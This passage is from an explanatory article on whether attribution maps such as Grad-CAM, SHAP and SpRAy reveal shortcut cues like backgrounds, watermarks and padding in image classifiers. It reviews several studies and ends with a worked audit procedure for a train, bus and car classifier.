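That map describes the classifier correctly, because the classifier does use the road. It uses the road to correct for the light, which works wherever the road and the vehicle are lit alike. It would be a mistake to infer from the map that the classifier treats roads as a sign of buses. Testing it on images of roads without vehicles would distinguish the two uses, since its answers would be no better than guesses.

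*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) analyses a two-feature case of this kind and warns that attribution methods don't distinguish suppressors from confounders. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) concludes that these methods therefore can't be used to answer questions about confounding. It is unclear how often this matters with photographs. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) says the effect in practice is hard to estimate and may differ a lot between applications.

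It is also unclear whether suppressors explain the attribution on black backgrounds. A background that is always black can't help a classifier correct for anything. A classifier that had learned to use the background to correct for lighting would still respond to the black pixels, but Adhikari and colleagues didn't test whether their networks had learned this.

### When the background is good evidence

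To test whether using the background is a fault, Sielemann and colleagues needed pictures that differed only in whether the background correlated with the class. Real photographs rarely allow this, so the team used computer graphics to make six datasets of 82 German traffic signs. The backgrounds come from 140 panoramas, half urban and half natural.

In three of the datasets, each sign appears where the German traffic code makes it most likely, so a wildlife warning stands in the countryside and a warning about children stands in a town. In the other three, the backgrounds are random. Each group has one dataset in which the camera always faces the sign, one with moderate variation in angle, and one with high variation, where the sideways angle has a standard deviation of about 27 degrees.

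They trained a ResNet-50 and two sizes of ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design, on each dataset. They then calculated object shares from positive attribution, using 16,400 frontal pictures with matching backgrounds.

| Object share, by network and camera variation in training | Kernel SHAP, random backgrounds | Kernel SHAP, matching backgrounds | Grad-CAM, random backgrounds | Grad-CAM, matching backgrounds |
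|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Small, none | 0.659 | 0.633 | 0.547 | 0.587 |
| ConvNeXt-Small, moderate | 0.654 | 0.633 | 0.627 | 0.588 |
| ConvNeXt-Small, high | 0.644 | 0.639 | 0.561 | 0.511 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, none | 0.637 | 0.619 | 0.815 | 0.687 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, moderate | 0.636 | 0.625 | 0.816 | 0.701 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, high | 0.643 | 0.629 | 0.844 | 0.767 |
| ResNet-50, none | 0.742 | 0.731 | 0.919 | 0.904 |
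| ResNet-50, moderate | 0.736 | 0.730 | 0.915 | 0.920 |
| ResNet-50, high | 0.737 | 0.741 | 0.920 | 0.916 |

Training on matching backgrounds usually lowered the object share, so a larger share of the attribution fell on the background. Kernel SHAP shows this in eight of nine comparisons and Grad-CAM in seven. For ConvNeXt-Small without camera variation, the two methods show effects in opposite directions.

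The researchers consider the differences significant because the averages come from 16,400 pictures and have narrow confidence intervals. But each figure comes from a single trained network, so the differences may partly reflect chance in training. As camera variation increases, Grad-CAM's figures for ConvNeXt-Small on random backgrounds rise from 0.547 to 0.627 and then fall to 0.561, which looks more like chance than an effect of the camera.

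The differences in accuracy were tiny, and every result was between 99.15% and 99.89%. Without camera variation, the ConvNeXt-Small trained on matching backgrounds reached 99.89% on a test with matching backgrounds, against 99.88% for the one trained on random backgrounds. On a test with random backgrounds, the first model reached 99.80% and the second 99.83%. These differences amount to about 5 and 15 of the 49,200 test pictures. But in every comparison, training on matching backgrounds gave better results on matching backgrounds and worse results on random ones.

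Using the background therefore helped slightly where signs stood in their usual places and hurt slightly elsewhere. For the same network, the background is a useful context cue on German roads but a spurious one in a depot full of signs.

Sielemann and colleagues expected more camera variation to draw attribution towards the edges of the sign, where the distortion is easiest to see, but they found only weak support for this. On random backgrounds, Kernel SHAP's object share fell slightly with camera variation for ConvNeXt-Small and rose slightly for ConvNeXt-Tiny.

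The range of sign shapes used in training had a larger effect. ConvNeXt-Small's object share on triangular signs was 0.657 when it was trained only on those signs and 0.583 when it was trained on all 82. Training on a single shape also raised the share from 0.647 to 0.689 for circular signs and from 0.722 to 0.753 for rectangular ones. For each shape, the increase was at least twice the Kernel SHAP difference between matching and random backgrounds for the same network and level of camera variation.

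The researchers' explanation is that shape helps to identify a sign when signs differ in shape, and a network can detect an outline only by comparing the pixels on both sides of it. Attribution just outside the sign may therefore come from the network using the sign's own shape. But the networks trained on one shape also had only 25 classes to learn and less than a third as many training pictures, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects from the effect of shape.

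Outlines probably matter at least as much for vehicles as for traffic signs, since the roofline helps to tell a hatchback from a saloon. We should therefore expect a good classifier to place some attribution just outside a bus. The sizes of the effects are less likely to carry over. Traffic signs are flat, standardised and designed to be easy to read, so a network hardly needs the background. A town background also rules out only some of the 82 sign classes, while rails almost identify a train. We expect matching backgrounds to affect both maps and accuracy more for trains than for signs.

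### Moving attribution onto the object

If attribution on the background were the fault, moving it onto the object should improve the classifier. Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022), in *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, tried this with seven vision transformers already trained on ImageNet. They trained each one a little further on 1,500 pictures with outlined objects, using the loss

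loss = 0.8 × (2 × background term + 0.3 × object term) + 0.2 × confidence term.

The background term penalises attribution outside the object's outline. The object term penalises attribution inside the outline that is below the maximum. The confidence term rewards higher confidence in the class the network already scores highest.

Accuracy rose by an average of 5.8 percentage points on ImageNet-A and 5.0 on ObjectNet, two collections of pictures that ImageNet classifiers often misclassify. It fell by 0.8 points on ImageNet itself. On sketches, which often have no background, the gain was only 0.9 points, as expected if the treatment works by reducing reliance on the background.

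Two of the printed examples involve vehicles. One network had misclassified a school bus in the snow as a snowplow, and another had misclassified a tank under tram cables as a tram. After the extra training, both classified the images correctly.

Penalising only background attribution lowered one network's accuracy from 81.5% to 66.0% on ImageNet and from 35.1% to 32.1% on ObjectNet. A network can reduce this penalty by lowering attribution everywhere, including on the object. The comparison doesn't include the confidence term alone, so it isn't clear how much that term contributed to the gains.

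*Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation* (Chang, Adam and Goldenberg, 2021) compares several ways to reduce reliance on the background. One penalises gradients outside the object during training. Another adds copies of the training pictures with the background replaced by scrambled pixels or noise. A third erases the object, fills the gap with generated scenery and trains the network not to give the original label.

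The table shows results for two sets of pictures with misleading backgrounds. One is the version of ImageNet-9 that puts each object on a background from the next class. The other is Waterbirds, with water birds pasted onto land and land birds onto water. Object focus is a score out of 100 for how well the attribution map picks out the object's pixels.

| Training method | ImageNet-9, object focus | ImageNet-9, accuracy | Waterbirds, object focus | Waterbirds, accuracy |
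|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild attribution penalty | 58.8 | 48.5% | 55.0 | 77.6% |
| Strong attribution penalty | 61.2 | 45.9% | 57.7 | 72.4% |
| Object erased | 58.7 | 50.0% | 48.4 | 85.6% |
| Background replaced | 61.6 | 53.3% | 50.6 | 80.7% |
| Mild penalty and both kinds of edit | 61.2 | 55.5% | 50.2 | 90.6% |

On ImageNet-9, the strong penalty and the combined method had the same object focus, but their accuracies differed by almost ten points. On Waterbirds, the network with the most object-focused maps was the least accurate of the five. The strong penalty made the classifier less accurate than ordinary training, which reached 47.5% on ImageNet-9 and 76.1% on Waterbirds.

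Across all the trained networks, object focus accounted for 40% of the variation in accuracy on these ImageNet-9 pictures and 8% on these Waterbirds pictures. In a third test, on photographs of wild animals from camera sites that weren't in the training data, it accounted for 16%.

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, assumed at first that good maps go with good generalisation, but found evidence against it. Their first task was to tell pictures with one cross from pictures with two. In training, a small box in one of the bottom corners indicated the answer, and in the test the corners were swapped. On this task, however, networks with better maps did generalise better.

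The relationship disappeared with chest X-rays. In one task, the networks had to detect enlarged hearts. In training, 90% of the healthy patients came from one X-ray collection and 90% of the ill patients from another. The test reversed these proportions. The researchers measured performance by the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing would score 0.5.

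Scrambling everything outside the relevant region during training raised performance from 0.70 to 0.77, but the attribution maps overlapped with that region no better than after ordinary training (0.38 against 0.40, where 1 is a perfect match). When the training data had no link between collection and illness, penalising attribution outside the region improved the overlap from 0.48 to 0.55 but hardly changed performance (0.93 to 0.94).

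A second X-ray task resembles the problem of camera angle. The networks had to detect pneumonia, which was correlated in the training data with the direction of the X-ray. The test data reversed this correlation, and ordinary training scored 0.20, far worse than guessing. A method that makes the network represent a picture the same way with and without its surroundings raised the score to 0.68, while the overlap fell slightly, from 0.10 to 0.08. The direction of an X-ray changes the whole picture, including the relevant region, so an attribution map can't separate its effect from the signs of illness. Viviano and colleagues likewise suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not always lie in a particular part of the picture. They add that their datasets were small and the changes between training and test large, so the relationship between overlap and generalisation may be stronger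 elsewhere.

### How these findings fit together

Chefer and colleagues compared each network with itself before and after one treatment, whereas Chang and Viviano and their colleagues compared networks that had received different treatments. A treatment can improve both a network's maps and its accuracy, but maps can still be a poor guide to which of two networks is more accurate, because some treatments improve accuracy a lot and hardly change the maps, and others do the reverse.

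The strength of the penalty also matters. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, a mild penalty raised performance by one to two points on all three datasets, and only the strong one did harm. Chefer and colleagues avoided much of this harm by choosing only settings that kept the drop in ImageNet accuracy within a limit.

Moving attribution away from a misleading cue should help most when the cue occupies a separate region of the image, like the box beside the crosses or the snow around a bus. It should help much less with camera angle or the share of the frame the vehicle fills, because neither occupies a separate region.

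### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies also support both sides. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) trains a classifier so that its attribution matches the regions that a second, trainable component selects as relevant. After training on LabelMe, it correctly classified 96.63% of Caltech-101 pictures, compared with 91.92% for the best competing method. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) suppresses the picture's irrelevant background before classification. This made predictions more robust to swapped backgrounds, but it changes the classifier's input as well as its attribution map.

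*Where Not to Learn* (2026) made attribution maps match objects more closely, even with attribution methods it hadn't used in training. But it warns that such a match doesn't prove what the model relies on. It includes comparison networks that use the same object outlines only to alter the training pictures. Such comparisons are needed because, as Chang and colleagues found, outlines can improve a classifier even when training doesn't try to change its maps.

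Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization*, show that a map can improve even when the evidence behind a prediction hasn't changed. They added a small layer, called a gate, that uses boxes drawn around birds to learn which parts of the picture to let through. With a transformer called Swin-T, this raised the score for how well Grad-CAM located the bird from 0.280 to 0.896. They then recalculated the maps without letting gradients pass through the gate, which left every prediction unchanged. The score fell to 0.256, lower than without the gate, so the improved maps had mostly reflected the gate itself.

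With a ResNet-50, the maps still improved under this check, but the model became only slightly more robust. Its accuracy on images with corrupted backgrounds was 72.0%, compared with 71.1% after ordinary training.

Liang and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell cats from dogs in pictures where the background usually indicated the answer. One classifier was trained with a direct penalty on its attribution maps, and 62% of its attribution fell inside the animal's bounding box. Yet on pictures that showed only the animal, the classifiers were right 50% to 52% of the time, no better than guessing, and swapping the background changed about 74% of their predictions. One possible reason is that a map cell over the cat can contain evidence from the carpet around the cat.

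## Whether maps find shortcuts nobody suspected

In most of the experiments so far, researchers guessed that rails, roads or object size might matter, then tested the guess. An engineer with a newly trained classifier may have no guesses and hope to get some from the maps. Maps have revealed at least two shortcuts that nobody had suspected, one of them in a vehicle class. But experiments with deliberately planted shortcuts suggest that maps are much better for confirming suspected shortcuts than for finding unsuspected ones.

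### A tag on horses and padding around aeroplanes

In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues compared LRP maps from a Fisher vector classifier and a deep network on VOC pictures. For some pictures of horses, the network's relevance lay on the horse and rider, while most of the Fisher classifier's lay on a source tag in the lower left corner, a small line of text crediting the picture's origin. About a fifth of the horse pictures have one. Nobody had noticed, because people rarely look through all 9,963 pictures in the collection and the classifier's test accuracy didn't reveal the problem.

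Two edits to the pictures confirmed what the maps suggested. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly weakened the Fisher classifier's response to them but hardly changed the network's. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse".

The researchers found the tag by looking at individual maps, which works well for a common cue. If a cue appears in a share p of a class's pictures, the chance that at least one of n randomly chosen pictures contains it is

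1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a tag appears on a fifth of the pictures, maps of ten randomly chosen pictures have an 89% chance of including at least one with the tag. If a cue appears in 1% of the pictures, the chance is about 40% with 50 maps, and it takes 300 to reach 95%. The person looking at the maps must also recognise the cue.

Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to reduce this work. It sorts all the maps for a class into groups, so a person needs to look at only a few from each.

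1. Compute an LRP map for every picture of interest.
2. Shrink all the maps to the same small size, which makes them faster and easier to compare.
3. Measure how similar the maps are to one another and group them by spectral clustering.
4. Use the eigenvalues from the clustering to judge how many well-separated groups there are, and inspect those groups.

A common measure of similarity for step 3, which Delzer and Bender describe, is

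similarity = exp(−d² ÷ 2σ²),

where d² is the sum of the squared differences between two maps and σ sets how quickly similarity falls as the maps diverge. The algorithm divides each map's similarities by their total, arranges the results in a square table P, and computes the eigenvalues of I − P, where I is the identity matrix. A group with no similarity to the rest adds an eigenvalue of zero, and a group with slight similarity adds a small one. A large jump after the small eigenvalues (an eigengap) therefore shows how many groups there are.

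Suppose there are four maps, two with a bright corner and two with a bright horse. Maps of the same kind have a similarity of 0.90 and maps of different kinds 0.05, ignoring each map's similarity to itself. The eigenvalues are 0, 0.2, 1.9 and 1.9. The jump comes after the second eigenvalue, so there are two groups. If all four maps were equally similar, the eigenvalues would be 0, 1.33, 1.33 and 1.33, and the jump after the first would indicate a single group.

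SpRAy separated four strategies that the Fisher classifier used on the horse pictures. One group of maps highlighted a horse and rider, and another highlighted wooden hurdles and other riding scenery. The other two highlighted the source tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide pictures. This shows that SpRAy can detect a shortcut the researchers already knew about.

Analysing the aeroplane maps revealed a shortcut that the researchers had missed when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand. The deep network accepts only square pictures, so the software pads the borders of the others. For aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue. The eigenvalues for the aeroplane maps had large gaps, and one of the groups consisted of pictures that the network recognised partly by this padding. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. Class averages wouldn't have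 revealed the shortcut, since aeroplanes had the deep network's lowest outside-inside ratio of any vehicle class in 2016.

The padding is good evidence that researchers can find an unsuspected shortcut by grouping attribution maps. But one success doesn't show how many shortcuts the method misses. To measure that, researchers need networks whose shortcuts they already know.

### Planted shortcuts

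Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) built such networks in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dog breeds. In each training set, they added an artefact (a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background) to the pictures of one class only.

They then checked that the network had learned the shortcut. They took pictures without the artefact that the network assigned to other classes, added the artefact, and calculated

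spurious score = pictures that switch to the linked class ÷ all pictures edited.

The researchers counted a network as faulty if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three artefacts. This is an edit test, so they knew what each network relied on before they computed any maps.

They tested four attribution methods: the plain gradient; SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture; integrated gradients, which adds up gradients as the picture fades in from black; and guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back through the network. They used a measure of visual similarity to compare each map with an ideal map that marks only the artefact. They regard scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table shows the results for the tag, on test pictures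 that contained it.

| Similarity to a map of the tag alone | Hand X-rays, faulty network | Hand X-rays, normal network | Dog breeds, faulty network | Dog breeds, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

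The maps of the faulty networks marked the tag, so they could have confirmed the suspicion of someone already looking for it, but the maps of the normal networks often marked it too. On dog breeds, the plain gradient matched the tag slightly better for the network that ignored it than for the one that relied on it, so an engineer who saw a bright tag there would have learned almost nothing about which network it was.

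The numbers may slightly overstate the false alarms, because the similarity measure also scores two maps as more similar when they are dark in the same places, and a map of a small tag is mostly dark. But the comparison between faulty and normal networks uses the same measure for both, and the differences on dog breeds are tiny.

Adebayo and colleagues also imagined an engineer who doesn't know about the tag and happens to look only at pictures without it. They compared the faulty network's maps of such pictures with the normal network's. Guided backpropagation, which had marked the tag best, gave the most similar maps (similarity 0.64 to 0.75), so it would have given the least warning. The other methods scored between 0.32 and 0.42. The two networks' maps did differ, but an engineer usually has no second network to compare with. Two normal networks might also differ that much.

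Background blur was even harder to detect. None of the methods reliably showed that a network relied on it, even when the researchers knew what to look for. This matters for vehicles because blur, like camera angle and the share of the frame a vehicle fills, changes how a region looks without adding anything that a person could recognise in a map.

The researchers then asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend dog-breed classifiers, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned some participants about possible spurious signals. Besides maps, the study tested TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score responds to a user-defined concept, and a method that lists the training pictures that most influenced a prediction.

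| Median rating | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, people who saw maps gave the faulty network a median rating of 3, compared with 4 from people who saw only its predictions. A 3 is the middle of the scale, so the people who saw maps doubted the network but didn't reject it. A warning didn't lower their rating further. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the network, and TCAV requires someone to name the concept first.

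### A white square in the corner

An experiment in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026), a set of lecture notes that an AI model wrote under Birchfield's direction, is more favourable to the maps. A small network was trained to tell cats from automobiles using 300 photographs of each from CIFAR-10, all 32 pixels wide. A second network of the same design was trained on the same photographs, but with a white square of 5 by 5 pixels in the top left corner of every automobile picture.

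The table gives each network's accuracy, and how often the brightest point of the map fell inside the corner square's area.

| Network and test pictures | Accuracy | Gradient peak in the corner | Grad-CAM peak in the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no square | 86.5% | not reported | not reported |
| Ordinary training, with square | 83.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained with the square, with square | 98.0% | 96% | 100% |
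| Trained with the square, no square | 63.0% | 56% | 92% |

On marked pictures, the second network scored 98.0% and the ordinary network 83.5%, so a test using only those pictures would have favored the second. Without the square, the second network's accuracy fell to 63.0%. On marked pictures, both kinds of map showed that the second network relied on the square, and neither wrongly indicated that the ordinary network did.

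That last result seems to conflict with the false alarms that Adebayo and colleagues found. This may be partly because the two studies used different measures. A normal network's map can mark a tag fairly brightly but peak elsewhere, so counting peaks gives fewer false alarms than comparing whole maps. The networks and pictures also differed.

More surprisingly, the maps often peaked in the corner even when the square was absent. The gradient's peak fell there in 56% of these pictures and Grad-CAM's in 92%. The corner makes up 25 of the 1,024 pixels, so a randomly placed peak would land there about 2.4% of the time. Birchfield attributes the difference between the methods to Grad-CAM's averaging, which smooths out noise in individual pixels.

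A map can be correct when it marks an empty corner. If the network has learned that a square there means "automobile", it may also have learned that no square means "cat", so the empty corner affects the answer. A person might dismiss a bright corner on one picture's map as noise, but it would be hard to overlook if it appeared on nearly every map across a few hundred pictures. Grouping the maps can bring out this kind of pattern.

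Birchfield, however, already knew where the square was and counted peaks there. The maps contained the information, but the experiment doesn't show that someone who didn't know the location would have found it. It also leaves out the most revealing accuracy test, which would put the square on the cats. A network that relied only on the square would get all of those pictures wrong.

### Asking which surroundings a prediction needs

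Gradient maps did badly in a test that focused on context. In *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation*, Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues (2019) studied networks that assign a class to every pixel, to find out which parts of the surroundings affect a particular object's label.

Their method, grid saliency, starts by replacing everything except the object with a flat colour. It then looks for the smallest part of the surroundings that restores the network's original confidence, by minimising

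λ × area restored + average confidence still missing on the object.

The setting λ determines how much confidence an area must restore to be included in the map. Suppose a picture is divided into 16 cells, with λ = 0.05 per cell, and a network is 0.90 confident that an object is a bus, but only 0.60 without its surroundings. Restoring nothing gives a penalty of 0.30, the missing confidence. Restoring four cells of road brings the confidence back to 0.90, so the penalty is 4 × 0.05 = 0.20. Restoring four cells of sky instead raises the confidence only to 0.62, so the penalty is 0.20 + 0.28 = 0.48. The map marks the road because it gives the lowest penalty. If the network had recognised the bus equally well without any surroundings, the map would be empty.

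To test the method, Hoyer and colleagues put handwritten digits on backgrounds with one texture in the top half and another in the bottom half. In the biased training sets, one digit always appeared with a particular texture in one half. The networks did worse on that digit when the textures no longer matched it, which shows that they had learned the link.

The researchers then measured what fraction of the background attribution fell in the half with the linked texture. Attribution spread at random would score 0.5. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients all scored about 0.5, while grid saliency scored above 0.9. Integrated gradients gave high values for the biased digits, but also for digits with no bias, so a user would have to choose a threshold to separate the two, which is hard when the bias is weak.

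Grid saliency needs an outline of the object, which the network's own output can provide, but it doesn't need the user to name a cue or to have unbiased test pictures. It examines only what lies outside the object, so it would miss cues such as graffiti on a wagon, camera angle or how much of the frame the object fills.

On Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes filmed from a car, 39% of the context attribution for correctly labelled cars lay on the road, 6% on other cars and almost none on motorcycles. When the network mistook part of a car for a motorcycle, 7% lay on the road and 22% on real motorcycles nearby, which suggests that those motorcycles contributed to the error. The road's 39% is harder to interpret, because cars usually have a lot of road around them. The researchers compared the shares with what surrounds each object and found that the network favoured road, pavement and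 other cars over buildings and plants. They didn't test whether it failed on cars away from the road.

### Audits in 2025 and 2026

A weakness of SpRAy is that it can split one cue into several groups when the cue's position varies. Among the horse pictures, it put the source tag in two groups because the tag's position differed between portrait and landscape ones. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, argue that grouping maps by where they are bright gives position more weight than meaning. A logo that moves around the frame could end up in many small groups.

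Their alternative, Segment Attribution Tables, uses a second program to find named parts of each picture, such as "wheel" or "watermark". The method then averages the attribution over the pixels in each part, ranks the parts within the picture and averages the ranks over many pictures. Positive and negative values within a part can cancel out, so a part with mixed evidence ranks lower.

In one experiment, researchers trained networks to tell horses from zebras, with a watermark in a random corner of some zebra pictures. They varied the share of zebra pictures with the watermark, then computed maps on test pictures that all had one. When 10% of the training zebra pictures had the watermark, it ranked last of 12 parts in the maps. At 15% it ranked second, behind the eyes, and from 20% upwards it ranked first. Accuracy hardly depended on the watermark until more than 25% of the zebra pictures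 had one. At 25%, accuracy differed by 3.6 percentage points between test pictures with and without it.

The maps therefore showed a response to the watermark before accuracy did. This is useful, but the comparison slightly understates what edit tests can detect, because accuracy changes only when an answer flips, and most zebras are easy to recognise by their other features. Adding the watermark and measuring the change in the zebra score might have revealed the reliance just as early.

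The watermark was also on the list of parts from the start. For an ImageNet classifier, the researchers asked a chatbot for 12 parts typical of each class and edited the lists. The fire truck list had parts such as the wheels, cabin, ladder and logo. Wheels ranked highest over 100 pictures, which seems reasonable, but the list didn't include the road or the fire station, so the table couldn't have shown reliance on either. Hinns and Martens acknowledge that wrong or missing parts can make the method less effective and that choosing them takes expert oversight.

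Delzer and Bender gave SpRAy a much harder test in April 2026. They trained networks on small datasets in which one feature strongly predicted the class. In most of these datasets, only ten or twenty pictures in a thousand broke the pattern. They then tested whether SpRAy could sort the pictures by that feature.

It did so almost perfectly for coloured squares, where the feature was the brightness of the background. For faces with a faint or bold watermark, it gave usable groups in only one of two versions of the data. Even in that version, only six of the 30 unsmiling faces it picked out as having the bold watermark had it. For photographs in which the person's gender predicted whether they were blond, it gave no usable groups.

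In one of their datasets, the task was to tell early ovarian follicles from growing ones under a microscope, and size was a natural cue because growing follicles tend to be larger. Of the growing follicles that SpRAy labelled as small, 63% actually were, although small ones make up only 15% to 20% of that class (the paper's counts vary). Grouping maps can therefore pick up something related to size, even though a single map can't show that size was the cue. SpRAy can also group attributions from a network's inner layers, where features that overlap in the picture may be easier to separate.

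But Delzer and Bender found these groups only after trying many settings, of which the choice of layer mattered most. Fully automatic clustering almost never worked, so they drew the groups by hand on two-dimensional plots. They knew which feature they were looking for, and they doubt that someone without that knowledge could have found the same groups.

SpRAy also found patterns that Delzer and Bender hadn't planned. In one dataset of tissue pictures, it grouped images with a black bar across part of them, which all happened to belong to the same class. In the blond dataset, it often grouped faces by background colour. Delzer and Bender had no labels for these features and didn't test whether the networks relied on them. They count the patterns as distractions because they were looking for something else, but an engineer with no prior suspicions would find the black bar worth investigating.

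In the third study, *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) start from a known cue and look for where in the picture it has its effect. Besides the classifier under examination, their method needs two networks trained on data in which the cue and the class are roughly balanced. One predicts the class and serves as a reference. The other predicts the cue, for example whether the background is land or water.

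For each picture, the researchers divide all three maps into cells and rank the cells by attribution. They use linear regression to remove whatever the reference network's ranks can explain, then compute

shortcut score = correlation between what remains for the classifier and what remains for the cue network.

A high score means the classifier's map resembles the cue network's in ways the reference doesn't account for. The researchers then find the cells that contribute most to this score and group the pictures by the resulting patterns. A cell can contribute because both networks give it more attribution than expected or because both give it less, so a bright cell in these maps isn't always one the classifier relied on.

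The groups helped find errors. On five datasets, the researchers used half of the test pictures to find which groups had high error rates, then ranked the other half accordingly. The top 20% of the ranking contained substantially more than 20% of the errors. An engineer could use such a ranking to decide which pictures to inspect first.

Hiding the marked regions gave less consistent results. As expected, covering the cells linked to the task usually reduced accuracy more than covering random cells. Covering the shortcut cells often left accuracy unchanged or raised it, but the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups of pictures shrank on some datasets and grew on others. Achara and colleagues don't consider these tests conclusive, partly because a covered picture no longer looks like the training pictures.

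All three studies tested their methods mainly on cues the researchers already knew about. The results show that summarising many maps makes a cue easier to locate, but none of the studies measured how often someone who did not already suspect the cue would find it.

### Auditing a train, bus and car classifier

Maps are therefore most useful as a source of guesses, which other tests have to check. An audit of a classifier that labels pictures as "train", "bus" or "car" could go as follows.

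1. **Compute the maps.** Make maps for several hundred pictures per class, including pictures the classifier gets wrong. Use at least two methods, one of which hides parts of the picture instead of using gradients. Compute each map on the picture exactly as the network receives it, with any padding, since a map cropped to the original photograph would have hidden the aeroplane shortcut.

2. **Group them.** Cluster the shrunken maps, then group them again by named parts, with "rails", "platform", "road", "text" and "border" on the list as well as parts of the vehicle. The clusters can reveal a cue that nobody put on the list, and the named parts can reveal one that moves around the frame. Look at the small groups too, and at bright areas with nothing in them.

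3. **Form a hypothesis.** State the cue, the class and the expected effect, such as "visible rails raise the score for 'train' even when there is no train". Count how often the cue appears with each class in the training pictures. If rails are no more common with trains than with buses, the classifier had no reason to learn the link. Add some hypotheses that don't come from the maps, because camera angle and frame fraction may leave no recognisable trace in them.

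4. **Run an edit test.** Add the cue to pictures of other classes and remove it from pictures of its own class. Make a control edit of the same size as well, to measure the damage that any editing does. For frame fraction, resize the vehicle and crop the street separately. For text like the logo on the garbage trucks, count which class the new errors fall into.

5. **Measure accuracy with the cue absent or reversed.** Collect real photographs of trains without visible rails, and of buses and cars with rails, for example at level crossings. Report the accuracy for each combination separately.

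An invented example shows how the last two steps fit together. Suppose the classifier correctly labels 200 pictures of buses and cars that have no rails. Pasting rails into each picture changes 60 answers to "train", which gives a spurious score of 0.30. Pasting in a strip of gravel of the same size changes only ten answers to "train", a score of 0.05. The rails themselves account for the difference of about 0.25. That is far below the 0.85 that Adebayo and colleagues required of their faulty networks, but it still means the rails change the answer for about one picture in four.

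The real photographs give these accuracies.

| Accuracy (invented) | Rails visible | No rails visible |
|---|---|---|
| Trains | 98% | 70% |
| Buses and cars | 75% | 97% |

An ordinary test would hardly reveal the problem. In the invented collection at the start, rails appear in 95% of the train pictures and 2% of the others, so a model that identified trains by rails alone would still be about 97% accurate overall.

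The 70% accuracy on trains without rails isn't enough to prove a shortcut, since those trains, like cars away from roads, may be harder to recognise. The 75% accuracy on buses and cars with rails is better evidence, provided that most of the errors are "train". Together with the edit test, it is strong evidence that the classifier relies on rails. These figures are less certain when there are few pictures. With 100 trains in a cell, an accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

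If the engineer then retrains the classifier to ignore rails, they have to repeat the whole audit with new maps. The new classifier may rely on platforms or overhead wires instead, and a test designed for rails wouldn't detect that.
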